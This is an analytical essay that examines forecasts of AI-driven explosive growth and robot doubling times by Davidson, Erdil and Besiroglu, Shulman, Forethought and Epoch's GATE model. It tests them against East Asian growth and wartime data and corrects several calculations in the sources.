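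In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson considers whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Like many economists, he splits world growth into growth at the technological frontier, catch-up growth and population growth. He expects catch-up to add only a small boost to long-run growth.

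The report discusses East Asia mainly in response to the objection that even China never sustained more than 10% growth a year while catching up, so 30% is out of the question. Davidson doesn't accept catch-up growth as a ceiling, but he takes the lack of precedent seriously. World growth has broken its own records before, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900, by the estimates he uses. An economist in 1400 who treated the fastest growth so far as a limit would have been wrong by a factor of ten. But these past increases don't show when, or whether, growth will break its record again.

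Davidson's positive case at least implicitly uses catch-up growth as a contrast. In standard models, adding machines to a fixed workforce has diminishing returns, so long-run growth depends on technology and population. He argues that AI able to replace workers would remove this limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu use East Asia to judge how much an economy could save. In one of their models, the economy spends its savings on equipment and on AI workers, and both produce output that pays for more of each. Technology and hardware prices stay fixed. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

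**cost of one AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000**

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that computer hardware able to do as much calculation as a human brain costs about $15,000, which means the economy must save at least 20%. They point out that Western countries have saved that much, and Japan, China and Singapore considerably more. East Asia therefore serves as proof that the required saving is possible, and its growth rates don't enter the calculation.

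At a saving rate of 40%, their formula allows an AI worker to cost up to about $40,000. That is enough to add a robot body, which their figure of $15,000 per AI worker doesn't include. A $50,000 robot working around the clock could replace about four people on normal shifts, adding about $12,000 per worker replaced. The total of $27,000 would require a saving rate of 30%, which is higher than in most Western countries but lower than the highest rates in East Asia. For physical work, the East Asian record therefore matters more to their argument than they suggest.

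The model's hardware cost rests on a best guess of the brain's computing power, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The formula also assumes that much less than 30% of the capital wears out each year, but chips that last four years lose 25% a year. Saving might not stay high either. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI could concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, but that people who expect to be much richer might see less reason to save. They find that delays of a few years before investment becomes productive would reduce growth only slightly.

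Shulman doesn't use East Asian growth rates in either of his interviews. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he uses Japan, a rich country with many people, advanced technology and few natural resources per person, to argue that a bigger workforce can produce proportionally more once capital catches up. He mentions China and Dubai as places that build cities extremely quickly because their governments allow it. His examples of fast growth in making physical goods are wartime mobilisation and companies such as Tesla and Amazon.

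He comes closest to discussing catch-up growth in his conversation with Patel, where he says that average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000. He uses this gap to estimate that AI coaching could make workers in poor countries five to ten times as productive, but the estimate leaves out the time needed to build tools for them. East Asia's experience suggests that this time could be the main obstacle. By Young's figures, South Korean output per worker outside farming grew by about 5% a year, and at that rate a fivefold rise takes 33 years. The comparison overstates the delay because South Korean workers also had to learn skills that an AI could supply immediately, but they needed machines as well.

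### Would workers that factories can make remove the brake?

All three writers infer that, because growth slows when capital grows faster than labour, an economy that could manufacture its labour wouldn't have to slow down. We can test the premise in East Asia, where capital did grow faster than labour.

China gives the clearest evidence. It still invests about 40% of its output, but its growth has fallen from 10% a year to about 5%. If 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy that invests 40% of its output and whose capital grows 5% a year must have capital worth four years of output, compared with 2.5 years in the earlier example. China's working-age population also stopped growing in the early 2010s, about when its economy started to slow.

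Young's figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect of faster labour growth. If labour had grown as fast as capital, with everything else unchanged, output would have grown 11.7% a year in Singapore, 14.9% in Taiwan and 15.4% in South Korea, doubling every four and a half to six years. This understates the effect, because the extra output would have paid for extra capital. If capital had always been worth 1.5 years of output, a country reinvesting 40% of its output would have doubled its capital about every three years, which is still much slower than doubling every year.

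The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticises both Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu for relying on a model in which output stays proportional to capital, however much capital there is. East Asia's growth is good evidence that economies run by people don't work this way, since output there grew more slowly than capital. But Erdil and Besiroglu's savings calculation doesn't start from that assumption. It starts from an ordinary model, in which adding machines alone brings smaller and smaller gains, and lets the economy buy AI workers as well. Output then stays proportional to capital and AI workers together. The criticism would hold if people remained essential to a large share of the work, and East Asia's growth doesn't show whether they would.

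If returns on capital in Singapore stayed constant, as Hsieh's results suggest, the country still had enough workers to use its growing capital stock. Something else must then explain much of its later slowdown, most obviously that it had less foreign technology left to copy.

The main objection to this inference is that these economies grew fast partly because richer countries had already invented what they needed. Lee (2016), in *China's economic growth and convergence*, argues that China's low starting income, relative to what it could eventually reach, allowed it to build capital and absorb foreign technology faster. He also credits high investment, education and openness to trade. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss research, similarly argues that China's growth was much like that of Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, but that China had more room to catch up. Because the other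 three slowed after their first fast decades, the column predicts that China will too.

South Korea's first big steelworks, at Pohang, shows how much a country could get from abroad. Construction began in 1970, and the plant opened a little over three years later, using Japanese equipment, Japanese engineers and money from a settlement for Japan's colonial rule. By 1981 its capacity had grown from about 1 million tonnes a year to 8.5 million, doubling about every two and a half years. South Korea didn't have to develop the furnaces or make the machines that made them. It could pay for foreign equipment by selling clothes, ships and eventually steel to richer countries.

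An automated world economy would have no richer economy to buy from or copy, and would have to make its own machine tools and chip-making equipment. It would therefore need more capital per unit of output than the Pohang steelworks did. Using foreign designs also helped South Korea avoid the delays and mistakes of developing its own.

The reply weakens the argument from East Asia that an automated economy must grow at least as fast as South Korea did. It does less to weaken the inference about labour. If the number of robots grows as fast as the stock of other machines, output per unit of capital needn't fall even when technology stands still, so growth could continue without anything new to copy. New technology would still speed up growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to supply it by doing research. They use an estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises American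 productivity by about 0.32%. With that estimate, growth would accelerate if a 1% increase in capital, including AI workers, raised output by more than 0.68%. The estimate comes from research by people at the technological frontier, so it already reflects how hard it is to invent things without anyone to copy.

Wiblin raised a version of the borrowing objection in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said a fast-growing company can hire people trained elsewhere and take over existing equipment, whereas a whole economy would have to train the workers and make the equipment itself. Shulman replied that Tesla had become a large part of world demand for the batteries it used, so its suppliers had to build new factories instead of just diverting supplies from other customers.

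China is a stronger example than Singapore, which was so small that it could buy almost anything abroad without straining foreign factories. By 2011 China was making about 45% of the world's steel, mostly for its own use, and no other country could have supplied that much. China built the mills itself and still grew by about 10% a year. But it continued to import many of its most precise machine tools, mainly from Japan and Germany, and an automated economy would have to learn to make those too.

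## Why does Forethought estimate a first robot doubling time of about a year?

For Forethought's estimate, Davidson and Hadshar compare what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment, and find that the factories earn back that value in about two years. They then assume that AI would make the factories at least twice as productive, which cuts the time to a year or less. A second calculation, based on the price and earning power of a humanoid robot, also gives about a year. Wartime production and East Asian growth contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

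Forethought calls the work a rough research note and warns that it is less confident in the methods and conclusions. It credits Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder with the idea for the first calculation. Binder later reached a similar figure with a more elaborate version of the same approach, so the two estimates are less independent than they look.

### Three stages

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. AI systems can learn office work from documents and screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. The technologies also improve at different speeds. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Forethought puts the equivalent doubling time for robots at one to four years, partly because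 Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year after forecasting falls of only 15–20%. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI at once, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfected design.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace them, and automated factories build more automated factories. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to be faster because small objects have more surface for their mass and can take in materials more quickly. They describe the stages as a simplification, and people could choose to stop at any of them.

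Some commenters on the note thought a superintelligence might skip a stage. One suggested it might find nanotechnology easier than clumsy humanoids, and another proposed growing robots from insect tissue, since fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days. A third saw no reason to coach human workers when AI could take over old factories and drones. The one-year estimate is for the second stage and assumes today's physical technology, so the estimate would matter little if either of the first two commenters were right.

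### A tenfold gain from directing people

Besides coaching workers through their phones, an AI could reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. The note multiplies three gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers perform like the best | about 2 times | Studies of mostly manual jobs, where the best produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
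| Average firms perform like the best | about 3 times | Studies of firms, where the best are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2 times | A guess |

The product is twelve, which the note rounds to ten. Forethought's summary says this could happen within a few years.

"The best" here means about one worker in 740, so the estimate requires AI to bring nearly everyone to a level that very few people now reach. One critic objected that the note assumes workers' output follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that copying the best workers would bring a much larger gain if a few people are many times better than the rest. A defender replied that studies of manual work usually find a bell curve. But the note's second calculation of the doubling time uses a study in which a worker three standard deviations above the middle is 25 times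 as productive as one in the middle. The note's sources therefore differ more than tenfold on how productive the best workers are.

The third gain is the weakest. One reader pointed out that most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, and that many office workers might prefer unemployment benefits. The extra workers would also need machines. If labour has a weight of two-thirds, as in the growth accounting of the previous section, four times as much effective labour with the same equipment yields only about 2.5 times as much output. Combined with the threefold gain from better firms, that gives seven to eight times as much output. Moving everyone would also lower productivity, as happened in American manufacturing when wartime factories gave their workers unfamiliar jobs.

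### How long factories take to earn back their equipment

The main calculation asks how long factories take to produce as much value as their own plant is worth:

**doubling time in years = value of physical capital / value added per year**

Value added is what a business sells minus the materials and services it buys. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, and dividing capital by value added gives 2.1 years. The note prints both figures in billions, but they must be in trillions, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an American economy then worth some $26 trillion. The note's text does the division correctly, but its summary table inverts the formula, which would give about six months.

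The $5.4 trillion capital figure is an imperfect measure of what the factories would have to copy. American statisticians count software and research as fixed assets, and they value old machines in their worn condition. If the figure follows both conventions, the physical equipment is worth less than $5.4 trillion, but buying it new would cost more than its current value.

Davidson and Hadshar also consider what the ratio leaves out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but the two treat this as a small correction because companies in a hurry have done it in less. Labour makes up roughly half of manufacturing costs, and robots would cost something too, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh this. They also assume that clever and tireless AI managers would make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Their figures for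 workers and firms imply a sixfold gain, but they assume less because building factories that fast would be hard. A gain of two to four times gives a doubling time of six months to a year.

The official statistics support a doubling time of two years, and the one-year estimate depends on a judgement about AI. That judgement extends findings about people and firms to machines, but a better worker doesn't necessarily get more out of a machine. A furnace that already runs all day produces about as much whoever is watching it. The gain would be larger in workshops where machines stand idle.

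The note's assumption about labour costs holds up better. American manufacturing employs about 13 million people. One $100,000 robot for each of them would add $1.3 trillion to the capital and lengthen the payback period from 2.1 years to 2.6. If robots worked around the clock and only replaced the hours people now work, about 3 million robots would be enough, and the payback period would be 2.2 years.

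Wear and tear matters more. The note doesn't subtract it, but it also leaves out compounding, the extra output from machines that start work before the two years are up. The table applies the growth formula from the opening section to the note's figures. It assumes wear of 15% a year, which is on the high side for today's factories, because these factories would run nonstop.

| Conditions | AI adds nothing | AI doubles output | AI quadruples output |
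|---|---|---|---|
| No wear, everything reinvested | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| Same, but each new plant takes a year to start work | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 15% wears out each year, everything reinvested | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 15% wears out, half of output reinvested | 7.6 years | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 15% wears out, half reinvested, a year to start work | 9.4 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |

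Building time isn't a small correction once growth is this fast. Plants that open today had to be paid for out of last year's output, when the economy was much smaller. If *L* is the building time and *g* the growth rate, growth satisfies

***g* × *e*^(*gL*) = output / capital**

when nothing wears out and everything is reinvested. With *L* at one year, quadrupling the productivity of the machines cuts the doubling time only from 2.0 years to 0.8, where without a delay it would fall to a quarter. AI would have to shorten construction as well as run the finished plants better.

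Reinvestment matters even more, and the note assumes that all output is reinvested. Singapore and China reinvested nearly half of theirs at their peaks. At that share, the doubling time is one to three years if AI doubles or quadruples output.

Manufacturing also depends on mines, power stations, railways and ports, whose equipment isn't in the $5.4 trillion but would have to double too. Binder corrects for this with input-output tables.

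Energy also limits how short the doubling time can be. A reader of the note pointed out that a solar-powered factory has to collect the energy for its successor's panels before the successor can run. Shulman said some thin-film panels take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. With such panels, doubling every year would take nearly half their electricity, and doubling every five and a half months would take all of it. Another reader replied that future panels could be far better, since duckweed doubles in days on sunlight. But the six-month end of the note's range assumes present technology, and doubling that fast with these panels would leave less than a tenth of the electricity for everything else.

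### A humanoid robot's payback time

For the second calculation, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots appear tomorrow. The robots can do any physical task a person can, unlimited AI directs them, and they build more robots without human help. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot does three times as much by working day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it also works twice as well as the average person, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, and the calculation uses $100,000.

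**doubling time in years = cost of making a robot / value of its work per year**

This gives a payback time of five months. The cheapest robots would repay their cost in six weeks and the most expensive in seven and a half months. The summary table again has the ratio upside down, which would give 2.4 years.

The note lengthens this for the reason Shulman gave, that when the robot population grows fast, its factories must be paid for in much less than the usual ten years. The note concludes that the added cost becomes bearable at a doubling time of about two years, when factory costs are five times as high but a robot has had time to earn about six times what it earns in five months. Two years is actually 4.8 times five months, but the error hardly matters, because only the factory's part of the cost rises fivefold.

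We can solve for the doubling time instead. If factory costs make up a fraction *f* of the price of a robot and *T* is the doubling time in years, then

***T* = (100,000 / 240,000) × (1 − *f* + *f* × 10/*T*)**

The doubling time is 13 months if a fifth of the price pays for factories, 19 months if half does, and two years if all of it does. The note's range of one to two years covers all three. The higher fractions are more realistic than they sound because, although a robot maker spends most of its money on parts, the price of each part includes the cost of the factory that made it, and so on back to the mine.

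Building fast also adds to the cost. According to the note, doubling in five months would mean finishing factories in weeks instead of the one to two years they take now, which would probably require much better technology.

Abundant AI, by contrast, would shorten the doubling time. If half the cost of making a robot today pays for human thinking, such as engineering and management, free AI labour would halve the price and cut the doubling time from 1–2 years to about one year or less. The note gives no source for the 50% figure.

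As with Shulman's figure, the $240,000 would fall once robots became common. If the same labour sold for a quarter as much, the simple payback would rise from five months to twenty. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first. It adds little support because both calculations use current prices, reach about two years before allowing for AI, and then divide by two or more based on judgement.

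### What history contributes

The note does not mention the Second World War, Liberty ships or East Asia's growth in its text or footnotes. The nearest link is a footnote that cites Todd's article to show how existing factories could switch to making robots. That article mentions that car companies switched to making planes and tanks.

The note checks its estimate against past growth rates. According to the note, the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, based on an industry count of about 4 million factory robots. It treats this growth of 12% a year as the pace before the feedback loop starts. Its examples of faster growth are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which doubled about every two years when there was demand for them.

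Public statistics roughly support this. The world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to around 700 in 2020, doubling every 29 months. Electric car sales rose from roughly 120,000 in 2012 to 10 million in 2022, doubling every 19 months. Smartphone sales went from about 120 million in 2007 to nearly a billion in 2013, doubling every two years, and then levelled off at around 1.5 billion.

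These cases show what ordinary demand can do, because nobody forced car makers or phone makers to stop producing other things. Their output grew more slowly than wartime production, which doubled in 5.5 to 13 months, but the growth lasted longer. All three are successes, whereas Lee's examples in the Asterisk interview, self-driving taxis and delivery robots, worked and still spread slowly. Each of the three industries could also buy glass, chips, steel and engineers from an economy much larger than itself, so we can't infer from their growth how fast that whole economy could double.

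Borrowing of this kind would also help robot production for a while. Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to convert existing factories to making robots at first, so the industry would need few new ones until production outgrew the existing plants. Suppose there are 4 million robots at the start and each costs $100,000. Doubling that number would take $400 billion worth of production, about 15% of what American manufacturing adds in a year. The sixth doubling would take $12.8 trillion, most of the roughly $16 trillion that manufacturing adds worldwide each year. If robots didn't get cheaper, the industry could rely on borrowed factories for about five doublings, and then it would have to build its own.

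This makes it hard to say which doubling the one-year estimate describes. The early doublings could be quick without any feedback loop, and according to the note, robot numbers won't track overall industrial expansion until there are enough robots to matter. The note's calculations describe the later stage, when factories have to reproduce themselves. Yet it cites the transition as a reason to expect faster early doublings than those calculations suggest.

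It then concludes that the first doublings will probably take "on the order of a few years" each. Elsewhere it says on the order of a year, and it uses one year to calculate how fast growth could become. The two estimates overlap if "on the order of" is read loosely, but ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take ten years at one year each and thirty at three years each.

### Why growth would speed up

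The growth rate doubles when robots become twice as easy to make, so the speed of acceleration depends on how much production it takes to halve their cost. Since there are no reliable data for robots, Davidson and Hadshar collect figures from other industries, mostly from a 2013 comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues and a 2020 study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The last column converts these figures into the percentages that learning curves normally use.

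| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% |
| Farming | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

Forethought infers that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. ARK Invest, an investment firm, doesn't publish the data behind its figure. The note calls chips an outlier.

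The next table shows how much this adds. It assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last by the same proportion, and that nothing runs out.

| Doublings of robots per doubling of the growth rate | Time to a thousandfold increase, if the first doubling takes 1 year | If the first doubling takes 3 years | Doubling time afterwards, from a 1-year start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 6.0 years | 9 hours |
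| 3 | 4.4 years | 13 years | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 17 years | 3 months |
| No learning | 10 years | 30 years | 1 year |

The note's table combines figures from Nagy and colleagues, who count units produced, with figures from Bloom and colleagues, who count cumulative research spending. The justification is that twice as many robots would give researchers twice as much data and twice as many chances to experiment. One reader questioned the figure for chips, thinking that their cost falls by 20–30% with each doubling of units produced, which would mean two or three doublings to halve it. Far fewer doublings of research spending are needed, because chip output has grown much faster than research spending.

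Wartime evidence suggests slower learning than the note's range. Lafond and colleagues found that labour hours fell 14% per doubling, which is near the slow end of that range, and that total costs fell 4%. If robots followed the 4% figure, the growth rate would barely rise over the first thousandfold increase.

A further caveat in the note is that it applies the learning curve to robots, but growth depends on the cost of everything needed to make them. If robots account for half the cost of expanding and become ten times cheaper, while buildings and power stations stay as expensive as now, the total cost falls only to 55% of what it was. The slowest-improving part of the system would then limit the speed of growth.

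A reader who expected something close to the *AI 2027* scenario argued that the range is too slow, because a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it built. The reply was that it might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-time gain and would not change the slope of the learning curve. The learning-curve formula supports this. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, learning ten times as much is equivalent to having built ten times as many robots, which cuts costs by about half. The reader then suggested that a superintelligence might learn 10,000 times as much. That would cut costs to about a twentieth, and if the gain arrived gradually, it would look much like a steeper curve.

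### The fastest possible doubling

Davidson and Hadshar, like Shulman, use living things to estimate where acceleration would end. They think bacteria may be too simple to build an economy, so they rely on fruit flies, which double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks in good conditions. The note takes days or weeks as the fastest doubling time that robots could eventually reach. One reader thought this was backwards because evolution reached these speeds without a designer, so a superintelligence could presumably do better.

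The note then checks that the robot population could grow enough to reach very short doubling times before hitting the planet's physical limits. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and each needed 100 watts like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, more than 10,000 for every person alive. Starting from fewer than 100,000 humanoids, that is a billionfold increase. With a first doubling of one year, the doubling time would fall to a few days if it takes five doublings to halve the cost, a few hours if it takes three, and less than a second if it takes one. The last figure suggests that the formula no longer gives meaningful results.

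The starting point affects the slower cases. Counting from the 4 million robots already working in factories allows only a 25-millionfold increase. The final doubling time is then about 12 days if the doubling time halves after every five doublings of the robot stock, and about 30 hours if it halves after every three.

Some readers thought growth would stop much earlier. One wrote that robot factories need energy and raw materials, and that the prices of both would soar. The note answers that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used less of a scarce material, replaced it or found better ways to mine it. It adds that human bodies are made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so machines that can do human work don't have to depend on rare ones. Another reader pointed out that most people in history lived close to the limit of what their land could feed. The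 historical argument therefore covers only about the last two centuries, when world growth never exceeded a few percent a year.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of its *ForeCast* podcast, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discussed the case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would set. If cost halves every three doublings, shortening the doubling time from one year to one week takes about 17 doublings, or some 140,000 times as many robots. If cost halves every five, it takes 28 or 29 doublings, and an industry starting from 4 million robots would reach the note's limit on their number first.

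Davidson and MacAskill also discussed why the case for self-improvement might be stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that robots can keep doubling with fixed technology, while software stops improving without new ideas. They considered whether authoritarian governments, which might find it easier to push through rapid building, could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. They also discussed whether a country with twice its rival's GDP might have a 30-year technological lead. That figure may come from the time an economy growing 2.3% a year takes to double. If output doubled every year, a country could gain that lead by starting one year earlier. If output doubled every three years, it would have to start three years earlier, and its rival would have longer to respond.

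## What evidence sets the speed of investment in Epoch's GATE model?

Whereas Forethought treated the time it takes to build factories as a small correction, Epoch AI's *GATE* slows investment by making each machine or computer chip cost more the faster the world adds them. The size of this penalty comes mainly from studies of British industry between 1970 and 2000 and of chip plants built between 1990 and 2020, along with some guesswork. None of the model's settings comes from wartime production or East Asian growth, and none of the works it cites is about either. Epoch mentions East Asia only in a later article, as a comparison for a result.

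### How the model works

In GATE, investment buys computing power, which trains AI systems to do more kinds of work. That work raises output, and part of the extra output buys more computing power. Once an AI system can do a task, the chips running it count as "digital workers", measured by the number of people needed to do the same amount of work. Investing in chips therefore adds to the workforce, and when AI can do every task, labour accumulates just as machines do.

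Output depends on physical capital and on the total of human and digital labour. At the default settings, doubling capital alone raises output by 27%, and doubling labour alone raises it by 57%. Tasks depend on each other, so the ones that only people can do limit how much the others can add to output.

An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital, to do what is best for a typical household over the long run. This choice sets the reinvestment share, and adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding quickly, determine how much equipment the investment buys.

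### What fast expansion costs

For ordinary physical capital, the model uses

**spending = *I* + *a* × *I*² / (2*K*)**

where *K* is the existing capital, *I* is the new capital valued at its normal price, and *a* is a number of years, set to 1. A world that adds 10% to its capital in a year pays 5% more than the normal price. One that adds 100% pays 50% more.

For computing hardware the formula is

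**spending = *Q* / (*na*) × ((1 + *a* × *I* / *Q*)^*n* − 1)**

where *Q* is the value of the existing hardware at the normal price, *a* is 2 years and the exponent *n* is 4. With *n* at 2, this would be the same as the first formula. With *n* at 4, costs climb much faster.

| Added in one year, as a share of what exists | Price of ordinary capital, relative to normal | Price of computing hardware, relative to normal |
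|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2.0 | 39 |

The model assumes that 30% of computing hardware fails or becomes obsolete each year. Adding new hardware at a rate of 100% of the existing stock per year would therefore double the stock in about a year, at ten times the normal price. Just replacing the lost hardware costs 2.3 times the normal price. That seems too high, because the normal price is based on Nvidia's H100 chip at about $40,000, the price resellers were asking in 2023 when AI companies were competing for scarce chips. The model probably counts some of the scarcity twice.

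Epoch's illustration of the penalty also seems to be wrong. In a simpler case, with *a* at 1 and *n* at 2, the world spends as much in a year as its whole existing stock is worth, and Epoch says that about 70% of the money would be lost to adjustment costs. The formula gives 27%. If *x* is the new equipment as a share of the existing stock, then *x* + *x*²/2 = 1, so *x* is 0.73. About 73% of the money turns into equipment, so Epoch may have mixed up the share lost with the share kept. The error doesn't affect the simulations, but a reader who relied on it would think that rushing ordinary investment was much more wasteful than the model assumes.

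### Where the numbers come from

The one-year figure for ordinary capital rests on two studies. Charlotta Groth (2005), in *Estimating UK capital adjustment costs*, used a similar formula on British data for 1970–2000 and found values of about 1 to 3 years. Groth and Hashmat Khan (2010), in *Investment Adjustment Costs*, found values from about 0.1 to 10, depending on the data and formula. Epoch chose 1 as a rough estimate and lets users pick anything from 0.5 to 2. A value of 1 is at the low end of Groth's 2005 range, where fast expansion is cheapest. Adding 100% in a year would cost 2.5 times the normal price if *a* were 3, and six times if it were 10.

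For computing hardware, Epoch had data on how long expansion takes but not on what it costs. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey found that 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020 took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Epoch concluded that chip makers can expand a great deal in just under two years without extreme costs, and set *a* to 2. It chose an exponent of 4 because it judged that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary goods, since making them takes very specialised machines and materials. Epoch allows exponents from 3 to 5, which put the price of adding 100% in a year at 4.3 to 24 times normal.

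Treating building time as a cost probably makes the model too fast at the start and may make it too slow later. In the model, the planner can double the world's chips this year by paying enough. In reality, a plant that takes two years to build makes nothing in its first year, whatever anyone pays. Buyers could at most outbid phone and car makers for the chips that existing plants produce. Later, if chip makers were sure that demand would double every year, they could start each plant two years early, and it isn't obvious why chips should then cost ten times as much year after year.

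The planner's willingness to invest matters as much as these costs, and the evidence for it comes from studies of households. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havránek et al., 2015) collected 2,735 estimates of how readily people put off consumption when saving pays more. Epoch used the American average, adjusted it because richer households seem more willing to wait, and assumed that people value consumption 5% less for each year of delay. With these settings, the planner lets consumption per person grow 30% a year only if investment returns roughly 48% a year after depreciation. Across the range of settings Epoch allows, the required return runs from 35% to 185%. The model doesn't use the direct evidence from Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China of how much whole societies have reinvested when returns were high.

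### How fast capital could grow

Suppose the planner invested everything. World output in the model starts at $110 trillion a year and physical capital at $450 trillion, so spending is 24.4% of the capital stock. If *x* is the new capital as a share of the old, then

***x* + *x*²/2 = 0.244**

and *x* is 0.22. Subtracting the 6.5% that wears out each year leaves growth of about 15% a year. If output kept pace, capital would double in about 4.5 years. Without any adjustment costs it would double in 3.9 years, so the penalty adds only about seven months.

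The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Growth of capital per year | Doubling time | Doubling time without adjustment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, all output invested | 15.5% | 4.5 years | 3.9 years |
| Adjustment costs twice as high | 13.8% | 5.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Adjustment costs ten times as high | 7.8% | 8.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Half of output invested | 5.1% | 14 years | 12 years |
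| Starting capital of $200 trillion | 38% | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Starting capital of $1,000 trillion | 4.0% | 18 years | 15 years |
| Ten times as much labour | 72% | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |

Epoch allows starting values from $200 trillion to $1,000 trillion, and going from one limit to the other changes the doubling time by a factor of ten. Groth's whole range changes it by about a year. The ratio of capital to output therefore deserves more attention than the friction.

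Epoch's estimate of the capital stock is quite rough. It multiplies world output of about $100 trillion by a saving rate of 27% and divides by a depreciation rate of 6% a year. At these default settings, saving only replaces the capital that wears out, so the capital stock doesn't grow, which doesn't fit the past few decades. If capital grows 3% a year, as world output does, the same method gives $300 trillion, and investing all output would double it in 2.8 years.

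The last row shows how the model reaches much higher speeds. Ten times as much labour working with the same machines makes about 4.5 times as much output, so far more can be invested per dollar of capital. Growth is then faster, and adjustment costs lengthen the doubling time by more than 40%, compared with 16% in the default case. Evidence about rapid expansion would be most useful in this case, which is also the one furthest from the British data.

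### What peacetime data miss, and what war data would miss

British industry expanded slowly in the decades that Groth studied. The data can show, for example, what it costs a firm to add 8% a year to its capital stock when it would normally add 6%. Using the same curve to predict the cost of adding 70% extrapolates far beyond the sample.

Economists usually infer adjustment costs from how slowly firms invest when investing becomes more profitable. But firms also hesitate because they aren't sure orders will last. During the war, the American government removed most of that worry by financing new plants itself. If this worry explains much of British firms' slow response, the estimates overstate the cost of a crash programme.

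They could also understate it. A British firm in a hurry could buy machine tools from Germany or hire engineers from a slower-growing firm. If the whole world tried to expand at once, everyone would compete for the same machine tools.

American machine-tool sales doubled about every thirteen months between 1939 and 1942. If an industry's stock of equipment grew at that rate, the model's formula for ordinary capital would put the price of the equipment at about 1.35 times normal, and its formula for computing hardware would put it at about nine times normal. Comparing the recorded costs of plants built in 1942 with those of similar plants built in 1938 could in principle show which formula is closer, but no such comparison went into the model.

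Such a comparison would have its own problems. Wartime manufacturers worked under price controls and contracts that repaid their costs, so their recorded prices don't reflect scarcity. The rush often caused losses that didn't appear on invoices, such as plants standing idle for lack of parts. The wartime fall in productivity that Field found probably includes much of this loss. GATE can't represent it, because the model holds productivity constant apart from what AI adds and applies its penalty only to new equipment. Part of the wartime growth also came from hiring idle workers and converting existing factories, which is little evidence of what new factories cost. The wartime data include no chip plants, which didn't exist yet.

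GATE's single planner makes the mixture odder, because it directs the whole world's investment, more like a war government than a market, but faces costs based on peacetime firms. By default, it immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, whereas American military spending took several years to peak even in wartime. The model's only cost for switching a fifth of the world's production from other goods to chips and research is the penalty for expanding hardware quickly. Yet Field's work suggests that switching was one of the most expensive parts of mobilisation.

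### The growth it produces

In the *GATE* results that Epoch announced, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of 3% a year while automation is under way, or about 6% to 60% a year. Output doubles every 12 years at the low end and every year and a half at the high end. Investment in computing exceeds 10% of world GDP, about fifty times its level at the time of the announcement.

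Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) gave details in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Growth could exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks for growth to exceed 30% a year. The default settings give 23% growth for 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

Ordinary capital can't supply most of that early growth. If capital grew at 15%, as in the worked example, it would add only about five percentage points to output growth, so digital workers would have to supply the rest. The speed of early growth therefore depends mainly on the assumptions about chips and how quickly more computing makes more tasks automatable. Groth's British data have little effect on it.

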